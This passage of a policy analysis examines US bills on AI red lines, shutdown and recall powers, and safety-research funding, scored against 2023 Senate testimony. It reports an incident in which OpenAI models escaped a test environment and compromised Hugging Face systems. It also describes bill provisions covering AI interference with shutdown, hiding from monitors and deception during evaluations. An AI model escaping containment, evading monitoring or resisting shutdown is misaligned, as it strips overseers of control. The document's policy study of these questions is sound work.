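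If companies couldn't sell a system without guaranteeing that it would never cross a red line, they would have to learn to build systems that allow such guarantees. Russell suggested several lines of research, including systems that can reason only in provably sound ways, and systems made of well-defined parts whose combined behaviour engineers can work out. He called this extra research a "side-effect" of the rules, but it may be the best reason for having them, because a developer would need to understand its model far better than anyone does now to guarantee that it would never copy itself.

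Ordinary testing can't provide the guarantee. If a tester gives a model *n* independent tasks and sees no breach, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the breach rate is about 3/*n*. After a million clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as three breaches per million tasks, or 300 a day if customers give the model 100 million tasks daily. Lowering the limit to one breach a day would take 300 million clean tests, and the limit would hold only if the model behaved the same way in use as in tests.

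A strict version of Russell's rule would have taken ChatGPT off the market, and few members of Congress would vote for that. A milder version would drop the requirement for proof and let a company sell a model until somebody caught it breaking a prohibition. This needs no new science, but it gives companies less reason to redesign their models, and enforcement may come too late if a copy has already escaped.

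Open-source models are a problem for both versions. Russell would apply the rule to every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. He notes in the same statement that it is trivial to remove the safeguards from open-source models. Anyone who can do that can probably remove the shutdown code too, unless computers block the altered version from running, as in his hardware proposal.

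### Backups, security tests and evaluations

Russell did not define self-replication or "cyberinfiltration" in either statement, and literal readings of both go wrong quickly.

A flat ban on copying would prohibit harmless and routine uses of AI. An agent could not copy itself to a backup server, even if an administrator told it to. Companies also run many copies of a popular model at once, and their software starts new ones automatically when demand rises. Under a flat ban, they could not run a model on two machines.

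A drafter would also have to define "itself". An agent usually consists of a model and a much smaller program that gives the model instructions and tools. If the agent copies only the program, the copy still needs internet access to the original model, which the developer can cut off. But a copy of the model's weights can keep running after the developer shuts down the original, which is the main reason to fear self-replication.

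Security testing raises a similar difficulty. Companies pay specialists to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and AI agents can do some of this work. "Cyberinfiltration of other computer systems" fairly describes it. Under American law, chiefly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a human intruder's liability depends mostly on whether they had authorisation. The same criterion could work for machines, provided that the permission comes from the owner of the computer being entered. The user's instruction can't be enough, since the user may be a criminal. An authorised test can also become a break-in if the agent follows a connection from the client's network into a supplier's.

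Evaluations are the most awkward case. To learn whether a model would copy itself or attack other machines, developers put it on a sealed network and try to make it do so. A prohibition without exceptions would punish companies for running these tests, and companies would soon stop running them. A blanket exception for evaluations would be just as bad, because a model may escape during one. A better exception would cover only what happens on machines set aside for the test.

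A rule based on consent would handle all of these cases reasonably well. It could forbid a system from entering a computer, or putting a working copy of itself there, unless both the system's operator and the computer's owner had agreed. The backup, the paid break-in and the sealed evaluation would then be legal, and the escape would not. But the rule would not stop a reckless operator who rents a thousand servers and tells his model to spread across them, because everyone concerned has consented. This is close to what Russell feared. Preventing it would take a rule about people, such as Bengio's proposal to make it a crime to deploy systems with dangerous capabilities.

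### What the bills forbid

S. 2938, as Hawley introduced it in the U.S. Congress, mentions self-replication once, listing it with scheming and potential use as a weapon among the behaviours that the Energy Department must analyse in its plan for permanent oversight. The bill does not mention breaking into computers, but an unauthorised break-in by an AI system, or an attempt at one, would normally count as an "adverse AI incident" because the system would have gone beyond what its operators intended. Neither would put the developer in breach of the bill.

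Hawley and Blumenthal both heard Russell testify in July 2023, so self-replication may be on the list because of him. The evidence is weak, though, because the companies had already put it on their own lists, and by 2025 it was a familiar item in safety testing.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. Congress, deals with computer break-ins through its definition of catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from control counts only above the Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Property can be intangible, which probably includes data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. A foreseeable risk that a model will break into 10,000 small firms and do $90,000 in property damage to each would not be catastrophic, because the total is $900 million.

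The Act is stricter about reporting. Its "critical safety incidents" include loss of control of a model and unauthorised exfiltration of its weights, regardless of how much damage results. If a model copied its weights to an outside server and then did nothing, the developer would still have to tell the government. The Act exempts some cases in which a model deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to provoke deception, but it doesn't exempt loss of control. A developer would therefore have to report a model that got out of its test network, which is roughly where a sensible red line would fall.

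A company could also write a red line into its own safety plan, which would then be enforceable under the Act. The Under Secretary might be able to require one in every plan, but the bill doesn't call for it.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | A behaviour to analyse for Congress | Not named, but reportable if the model takes its weights or escapes control | Not among the sponsors' published examples |
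| Breaking into computers | Not named, but usually an adverse incident | A catastrophic risk if unsupervised and above the damage threshold | A dangerous capability to remove |
| Main consequence | Tests and a report | Mitigation, and reports of serious incidents | Removal of the capability, or a ban on the system |
| Is the behaviour itself forbidden? | No | No | No, but the bill forbids systems with certain abilities |

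### Precursor traits

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence and also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

The sponsors have been less consistent about how the bill would treat hacking. In the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". That suggests a company could keep a system after removing the capability. But according to a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, the systems the bill would outlaw include those that can subvert shutdown commands.

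A trait is something a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. Russell's rule concerns whether a system will break into a computer, while a ban on the trait covers every system that could. One advantage of banning the trait is that officials can test for an ability before it causes harm. If only the behaviour is banned, they may not detect a violation until a system has already copied itself to another computer.

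Dangerous abilities are hard to ban because they are often useful too. A model that can find a security flaw in a hospital's network can help the hospital fix it. Any model that writes decent fiction can also tell a convincing lie, and a programming assistant that edits its own settings arguably modifies its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors could reply that present systems are what worry them, since their case for the bill rests on recent accidents. But that reply fits poorly with the bill's title, which promises to ban something most people think of as still in the future.

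Some of the bill's language seems to come from Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938, which defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". The Sanders-Casar summary has the same phrase, except with "a broad range of domains" instead of "most domains". Both definitions also cover systems that "can easily be modified" to qualify. The drafters may have copied S. 2938 or worked from a common source. S. 2938 uses its definition only to tell the Energy Department what to study. Its definition also requires two further characteristics, one of which is the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Sanders and Casar made the human-performance part sufficient on its own, made self-modification a separate ground for a ban, and added prison sentences.

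A prohibition on self-replication as such still scores 0, although the duty to study it scores 3, as does removing the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. For the prohibition, at least, the evidence is against the theory that the professors' testimony made strange proposals respectable. If it had, the ban should have spread to members who never sat on Blumenthal's subcommittee. Sanders and Casar are a good test, because they wanted the toughest AI law anyone had introduced and had several accidents to point to. They singled out deception, self-modification and hacking, but did not mention self-replication in their published examples.

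### Containment after the OpenAI incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, responded in August by proposing to add provisions on containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) quotes him as saying that the bill already "assumed" a lot of work on containment, because outside assessors would check for it. He now wanted "explicit containment prescription guidelines". It is unclear from this phrase whether companies would have to follow the guidelines, but he was asking for ideas on how to go beyond voluntary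 participation. He hoped that by the end of the year Congress and the government would at least have worked towards stopping models from getting out.

A containment rule is a duty to mitigate. It might require a developer to test a model's hacking skills only on a network with no route to the internet, with someone watching who can stop the test. A developer that did this would have obeyed the law even if the model escaped, whereas under a red line the escape itself would break the law. Containment rules have the practical advantage that an inspector can check a network before anything goes wrong, without a theory of how the model thinks. They also apply inside the laboratory, while Russell's remedy of removing a system from the market can't affect a model that isn't on sale yet.

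In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) read the incident as evidence of deep flaws in both the cybersecurity of frontier laboratories and the structures that oversee AI, which supports rules about security practice. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the real lesson was not that AI had gone rogue, and that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. If she is right, a law focused on the AI's misbehaviour could be too lenient on the people who built an insecure test environment. A red line could avoid this if the penalty falls on the developer, as Russell intended.

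The incident also drew attention in the Senate. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Hawley had written to Altman about plans for a Homeland Security subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's role. IAPP thought the chance of an AI safety law before the November election might be remote, and none passed. Subramanyam's proposal scores 0 until wording for it appears in a published outline or bill.

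### Human control of nuclear launch

In a footnote, Russell proposed his most modest red line, a ban on AI in the nuclear launch chain. He wrote that a general ban on autonomous weapons seemed politically difficult, but he saw an "excellent opportunity" for this narrower ban because the United States and China had both said that AI should not take part in deciding to launch nuclear weapons.

Members of Congress had proposed this before he did. In April 2023, three months before the hearing, Senator Edward Markey (D-Massachusetts) and Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Ken Buck (R-Colorado) introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or choose targets for one, without meaningful human control. Neither chamber's armed services committee approved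 it, so it scores 3.

A weaker version became law in the defense authorization act of December 2024, a must-pass bill. The act includes a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision scores 6, the highest score for anything resembling one of Russell's red lines. It was also about the easiest of them to grant, because the Pentagon had already adopted human control as its own policy in 2022, no company was selling a product that the rule would threaten, and a statement of policy carries no penalty.

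The statement is probably narrower than what Russell had in mind, too. Early-warning software might report to a president that missiles are on their way and that there are ten minutes to decide. People would still give and carry out the order, but an AI error could have determined the decision. A ban on AI anywhere in the launch chain might cover that software, while a rule about human action at the end would not.

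### The right to know one is talking to a machine

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework already included Russell's proposed right to know. In October 2025 they went further with the GUARD Act, which is mainly about protecting children from AI companions. It would require chatbots to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every 30 minutes after that, that they are not human. Russell's request therefore rates at least 3 on the scale.

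The two senators had heard Russell ask for disclosure, but many others had also called for it by then. California has restricted undisclosed bots in sales and elections since 2019, and Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced a bill in 2023 that would have required labels on chatbots and AI-generated content.

Labelling content is a different protection, though people often discuss the two together. A wide-ranging AI text that Sen. Blackburn's office published in 2026 includes a title on *content provenance*, information attached to a picture, recording or document that shows where it came from. This could help someone who sees a faked photograph of a politician, but it would do little for someone on the phone with a synthetic voice, who has no file to inspect and needs to be told during the call that the voice is synthetic.

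Disclosure rules also depend on the honesty of whoever runs the machine, and a fraudster will ignore them. Russell seems to have anticipated this, since he suggested that better online standards for proving identity might also be necessary. It is also not always obvious when someone is interacting with a machine. The recipient of an AI-written email is nominally corresponding with a person if an employee reads it, changes one word and sends it, but not if the employee sends a thousand such emails an hour without reading any. A statute would have to draw the line somewhere between these cases.

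## Mandatory recall and emergency orders

Russell proposed removing from the market any system that broke one of his prohibitions, because he wanted a penalty that companies would fear more than a fine. By November 2026, three groups of House members had proposed letting the government stop a model already in use. All three proposals would leave the decision to an official, which is closer to what Marcus asked for than to what Russell wanted.

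A *recall* is an order to take a released model off the market until its developer meets some condition. People often confuse it with four other powers. Suppose a model on sale begins telling users how to grow a dangerous virus.

- A *refusal of release* would have kept the model from the public in the first place, but it is no use once the model is out.
- A *fine* takes money from the developer, which may go on selling the model.
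- A *corrective order* makes the developer fix the fault by a deadline, for instance by retraining the model, usually while people keep using it.
- A *technical shutdown* stops the computers that run the model. The developer can do this without any order, and can start them again an hour later unless an order forbids it.

A kill switch and a recall power are therefore both necessary. A developer may be unable to obey a recall without a working switch, and if there is no recall power, the developer decides when to switch the model back on.

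### Cars, medicines and downloaded files

An American carmaker that discovers a safety defect must tell the federal road safety agency and the owners, and repair the cars for free. The agency can order a recall after an investigation, but manufacturers start most recalls themselves, and a quarter or more of the recalled cars typically never come in for repair. The FDA, by contrast, can't order a recall of most drugs. It asks companies to recall them, and they nearly always agree because the agency can go to court or warn the public. The health secretary may also suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug is an "imminent hazard". Health secretaries seem to have used that power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin.

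A hosted AI model, one that runs on servers the developer controls, is much easier to recall than a car because the developer can withdraw it from every customer within minutes. Recalling a model is much harder than recalling a car once the developer has released the model's weights. A recall could stop further downloads but wouldn't erase the copies on other people's machines. Drivers who ignore a recall are usually just busy, but people who keep a recalled model may be the ones whose access worried officials.

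The government has already forced two hosted models off the market without a recall law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came three days after the launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control order forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5*. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could not block only foreign nationals and withdrew both models worldwide.

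### Whether recall should be automatic

Russell's plan would make recall automatic after any breach, however minor, while the agency Marcus proposed could choose not to order one.

That choice affects how much companies spend on prevention. Suppose a recall would cost a company $5 billion and its model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking a rule. If a recall always follows a breach, eliminating that risk is worth $1 billion to the company. If officials order a recall after only one breach in ten, it is worth $100 million.

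Automatic recall could also do a lot of damage over a small fault. Russell's list of forbidden behaviours included defaming real people, so one false story about a small-town mayor could force the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. An official with discretion would presumably ask for a correction instead.

No bill makes recall automatic when a model misbehaves. Under S. 2938, developers lose the right to deploy a model if they stop cooperating with the Energy Department's tests, but not if the model misbehaves. The Sanders-Casar ban on certain abilities would presumably force some models off the market even if they had never misbehaved. Russell's proposal for automatic recall scores 0, and Marcus's discretionary version scores 3 because of the FRONTIER Act.

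The sponsors of that Act are House members who never sat on Blumenthal's subcommittee. The government had forced two models off the market just before July 2026, which probably did more to build support for recall than the 2023 Senate testimony. Sponsorship from outside the subcommittee is still what one would expect if the testimony had helped make the idea respectable.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

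As Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. Congress, section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The procedure has six steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
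3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days.
4. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request.
5. The Secretary may then issue a final order lasting 90 days, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding, but the number of renewals has no limit.
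6. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger has passed. If the developer applies for this, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

Under these deadlines, a developer benefits from asking for a hearing quickly. If it waits until day 10, the Secretary can take until day 40 to decide and still has five days to issue a final order. If it asks on day 1, the decision is due by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, on day 38 at the latest.

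At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Federal contracting rules define that phrase as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The Secretary, who gave the order, also picks the hearing officer and is responsible for deciding whether the order was justified.

A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary has issued a final one, unless it argues that the law is unconstitutional. A 45-day suspension that expires without a final order might therefore never come before a judge. Developers can challenge final orders in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The court may overturn an order that is unlawful, "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Secretary's decision therefore has to be reasonable, but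 the court doesn't have to agree with it. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the emergency power applies only above the Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The threshold concerns harm that a model might do, so a break-in that did little damage could still be relevant as evidence that a far worse one was coming.

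The definition of "imminent" may be looser still. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and the bill uses the same words. Read literally, this requires the *risk* to be present, but the catastrophe could be years away. A model that might one day help somebody make a weapon presents that risk today. A court might well read the phrase more narrowly, since the section is about emergencies, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a time limit.

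Section 8 also deals with copies, but differently from Russell. An order covers modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs or weights, so a company couldn't escape the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, which probably excludes a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

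### The fines set against revenue

Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A provisional order can run for at most 45 days, so one violation lasting that long could cost up to $450 million (45 × $10 million). Under S. 2938, refusing to take part in testing for 45 days would cost at least $45 million (45 × $1 million). The table compares both amounts with what companies of different sizes earn in 45 days.

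| Company | Revenue in 45 days | $450 million as a share | $45 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside the FRONTIER Act's top tier, $1.67 billion a year | $205 million | 219% | 22% |
| OpenAI in 2025, about $13 billion a year | $1.6 billion | 28% | 2.8% |
| A company earning $40 billion a year | $4.9 billion | 9% | 0.9% |

The $450 million figure is the maximum fine for disobeying an order about a dangerous model, while $45 million is the minimum fine for refusing to let the government test one. The figures therefore don't show which bill is harsher.

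For the largest companies, fines alone would be a weak deterrent. If a suspended model brought in more than $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year, the revenue from disobeying would exceed the largest fine for a single violation. But anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed somebody else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably deter an executive more than a fine that shareholders pay.

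### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, who had helped introduce the nuclear launch bill in 2023, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a separate shutdown power in July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". The House lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July, so it scores 3.

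This bill comes closer than any other to Russell's proposed duty to build in an off-switch, but it lacks the two most distinctive parts of his version. It doesn't mention copies that a system has made of itself. It also requires a developer that discovers an incident to report it within 15 days, but doesn't clearly require the developer to switch anything off until the Secretary orders it. The bill therefore shows little sign of having come from his testimony.

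Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. This category has no damage threshold and could cover many ordinary malfunctions, although the Secretary's order must be proportionate.

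The bill covers systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If an hour on an advanced chip costs $2 and the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat below the usual threshold of 10²⁶. That number would double whenever the price of computing halved, so a model could cease to be covered without becoming any safer. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year and offer it through a hosted service or similar means. A developer that only publishes weights for download would probably not be covered.

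| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Length of an order | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No limit in the text |
| First appeal | A hearing, decided within 30 days | A petition, decided within five days, with silence counting as refusal |
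| Access to a court | Only after a final order | At any time in the first 60 days |
| Largest daily fine for disobeying | $10 million | $20 million |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the break-in at Hugging Face and the government's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. The bill's text doesn't fit either case very well. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing, and *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agent went rogue during a security test. The government could argue that red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agent had left, but the bill doesn't set that condition for "other structured testing".

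In Anthropic's case, officials feared that users might get around a model's safeguards. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after deciding that an incident had occurred, so even a well-founded fear of one would not be enough.

The dates may explain this. The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, and according to Rozen, OpenAI's announcement came only "days" before 23 July. Lieu's staff had probably written most of the bill before the public knew about the break-in.

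An odder clause near the end of the bill excuses any technical defect that the developer corrects within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a company that found its off-switch didn't work could legally leave its model running for a month while it repaired the switch.

Several safety groups support the bill, and Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but few people would tell a pollster that they opposed being able to shut down an AI model. Support might fall if the question mentioned the services that would stop working along with the model.

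### Orders short of a shutdown

Trahan's November 2026 plan for an updated FRONTIER Act adds corrective orders. Section 8 of the July bill already allows something similar in an emergency, because the Secretary can forbid a model's release unless it has particular safeguards, and must describe any fix that would end the danger. Outside an emergency, a developer must reply when its independent verifier recommends a repair, but doesn't have to agree to it. Corrective orders would fill that gap if officials could use them before a danger became catastrophic and imminent, but would add very little if they had the same trigger as section 8. They score 1 because there is no bill text yet.

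The SAFE AI Act outline also scores 1 for its emergency power. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs described it as "targeted" authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" is a more natural word for an emergency than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending", and "serious" suggests a lower bar than 50 casualties. The scope of both terms will depend on how the drafters define them.

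### Fair process, politics and lost services

The June order shows what can happen when the government has no emergency procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not made the order public. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position and considered the problem narrow. Under section 8, the company would have received the basis for the order in writing, and the Secretary's evidence if it asked for a hearing. The public might still have learned nothing, because the Secretary is required to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

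A president could also use such a power to punish a company he disliked or help one he favoured. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration acted after another company claimed to have got around Mythos's safeguards and Anthropic declined to pause the release. The report gives no evidence of an improper motive. But if a complaint from another company can lead to a shutdown, rivals have a reason to complain, and the threat of an order alone may make a developer give in on an unrelated matter.

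The FRONTIER Act offers several safeguards against this. The Secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration that described its worry as ordinary national security could argue that section 8 didn't apply.

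These safeguards all protect against too many orders. The bill does much less about the opposite danger, a Secretary who never issues one. An independent verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to act or explain a refusal. The regular reports to Congress must list the orders issued but needn't mention the requests turned down. Health secretaries have rarely used their power over dangerous drugs, so a developer might reasonably expect never to receive an order, and the incentive Russell wanted would then be very small.

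Customers have a different complaint, that a recall takes away a product they may depend on. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about the Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The Secretary would also have to consider whether to require that developers be able to slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or move users to an earlier version. A developer that receives an order would have to warn its users as far as practicable.

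Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available in June, so its customers could switch to them. Switching is easy for someone who uses AI to draft letters, but a hospital that had spent months checking one model's advice on drug doses would have to check the replacement too.

Section 8 would let the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model. A hospital could keep its service while the public lost access to the model's hacking capabilities. But such an order works only if the developer can tell its users apart, and Anthropic said it could not distinguish foreign nationals from other users.

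## Public money for AI safety research

Russell expected the threat of recall to make companies pay for safety research, since no government agency could match the companies' budgets. Bengio also wanted governments to contribute large sums. Congress has supported public funding more readily than licences or recalls, and its spending laws for 2024 and 2026 came with money for a federal body that tests advanced AI. But that body got at most $10 million a year, and nobody in Congress has proposed anything close to the sum Bengio wanted.

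### What Bengio asked for

Bengio's demand that the world spend at least as much on safeguards as on more capable AI covered more than government budgets. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he wanted incentives for companies as well as direct investment in non-profits, and he counted work on hardware, cybersecurity and national security as safety.

Bengio's target is a ratio, so if companies double their spending on capabilities, the safety budget has to double too. Congress could also end up further from the target by spending more on AI. If it gave AI research an extra $32 billion a year and 5 per cent went to safety, safety would gain $1.6 billion, capabilities might gain as much as $30.4 billion, and the gap between them would grow by up to $28.8 billion.

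Bengio separately requested laboratories for countermeasures. He wanted safety research to find ways of building AI that does what its makers intend, with the results open to everyone. But he thought some of the work on countermeasures should be classified.

Bengio combined the two requests in December 2023, at the Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" where Russell also spoke. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) proposed that governments fund several non-profit laboratories, spread across liberal democracies, to do both kinds of work. These frontier laboratories would have their own advanced systems. If one system went rogue, the other laboratories could help defend against it.

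This version would cost far more, since training a single frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also blurs the difference between safety and capabilities research, because a public laboratory that builds frontier AI for defence would also advance AI capabilities. Bengio was aware of this and warned against setting off a race. He suggested including independent academics and representatives of civil society and other countries on the laboratories' boards, which might prevent abuses of power but would not obviously slow AI development.

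### Three things that budgets call AI research

Money for "AI research" can pay for three different things. *Capabilities* research enables systems to do more, such as forecast the weather or write better software. *Access* programmes give researchers computers and data and let them decide what to study. *Safety* research looks for ways that systems fail or deceive their operators, and for ways to prevent both.

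Safety research overlaps with commercial AI research. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company might have paid for it anyway. Budget documents rarely separate the two. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is expected to make nearly 10,000 new competitive awards with its 2026 budget. To count the ones that concern AI safety, someone would have to go through the grants by hand.

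The NSF has one clearly labelled AI safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it set up in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, a private foundation. It planned to award about $20 million and announced the first $10.9 million that October. Russell had told the Senate that this small programme was far from enough. It already existed when he testified, so his testimony can't have led to it, and part of the money was private.

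### The $32 billion roadmap

In a roadmap published on 15 May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked for at least $32 billion a year for "(non-defense) AI innovation", the largest sum that any senators proposed for AI research. The group's four members were the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They had organised nine forums with more than 150 experts, including the one in December.

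The senators' $32 billion figure came from a national commission on AI and security, which proposed it in 2021, rather than from the professors. Ambrose (2024) explains in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* that the commission put federal spending on AI research at about $1 billion in fiscal 2020 and wanted to double it every year for five years, which would produce that figure. By fiscal 2023, federal agencies were spending about $3 billion, including $1.8 billion on research with AI as its core subject.

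The roadmap sets no funding amount for AI safety. Its long list of priorities includes robotics, chip design, smart cities, election grants and new computers for the officials who enforce export controls. One item covers both the government's new AI Safety Institute and overdue repairs to the buildings of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research on making AI transparent and explainable is one of many themes on the list. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* noted that the document called for few explicit guardrails.

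A separate list for defence comes closer to what Bengio wanted. It includes tools for evaluating models at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and work on reducing AI-assisted chemical and biological threats. This covers part of his request for countermeasures against both rogue systems and people who misuse AI. The list does not include his proposed network of laboratories under multilateral oversight, which still scores 0.

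Schumer wanted to use emergency appropriations because Congress had capped ordinary spending for 2024 and 2025. He expected defence to need about the same amount on top of that. Congress never passed the emergency bill. The roadmap therefore scores 1, for AI research in general, and Bengio's demand for equal spending on safety scores 0.

### Why a programme can have sponsors and no money

Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An *authorisation* sets up the programme and often states how much Congress may give it. An *appropriation* then lets the agency spend money from the Treasury. Different committees write the two kinds of bill. An authorisation can cover many years, while most appropriations cover one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September.

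A member of Congress can sponsor a generous authorisation without finding the money for it or cutting anything else. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $17.8 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2026, but Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion.

The CREATE AI Act, an authorisation bill introduced in 2023, has not become law. It would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computers, data and software for researchers who don't work at large companies. A federal task force designed the resource and in January 2023 estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF has run a much smaller pilot since January 2024. The senators' roadmap endorsed the bill. Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) noted that two of those senators, Heinrich and Rounds, were among the bill's sponsors.

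The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. House members reintroduced their version as H.R. 2385, and the House Science Committee approved it and nine other AI bills in June 2026 (*Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*). It scores 4.

The bill's effect on safety would depend on who used the computers. Amodei recommended the computing resource to the Senate in July 2023 because it would let more researchers study the risks and develop countermeasures. That is a reasonable hope, since few universities can afford to run experiments on very large models, but the same computers could help someone else train a more capable model. His testimony is very unlikely to have prompted the bill, which the sponsors introduced that same week, after the task force had spent more than a year on the design.

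### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Its job was to develop tests for advanced models. In 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models. No statute created the institute, so a later administration could rename or close it without Congress's approval.

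Two bills in 2024 would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) with Young, Blackburn and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. Obernolte's counterpart bill in the House, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, left the word "safety" out of the institute's name. Committees approved both bills, but neither reached a floor vote, so the idea scores 4.

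In June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary agreements, and still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, including some that worried the professors. Under its new instructions, it puts more weight on assessing foreign AI and is also meant to resist what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

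The new name did not bring a new budget.

| Fiscal year | Name | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | No separate sum, because a stopgap law mostly extended the previous year's budgets |
| 2026 | CAISI | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | CAISI | Not settled by November 2026 |

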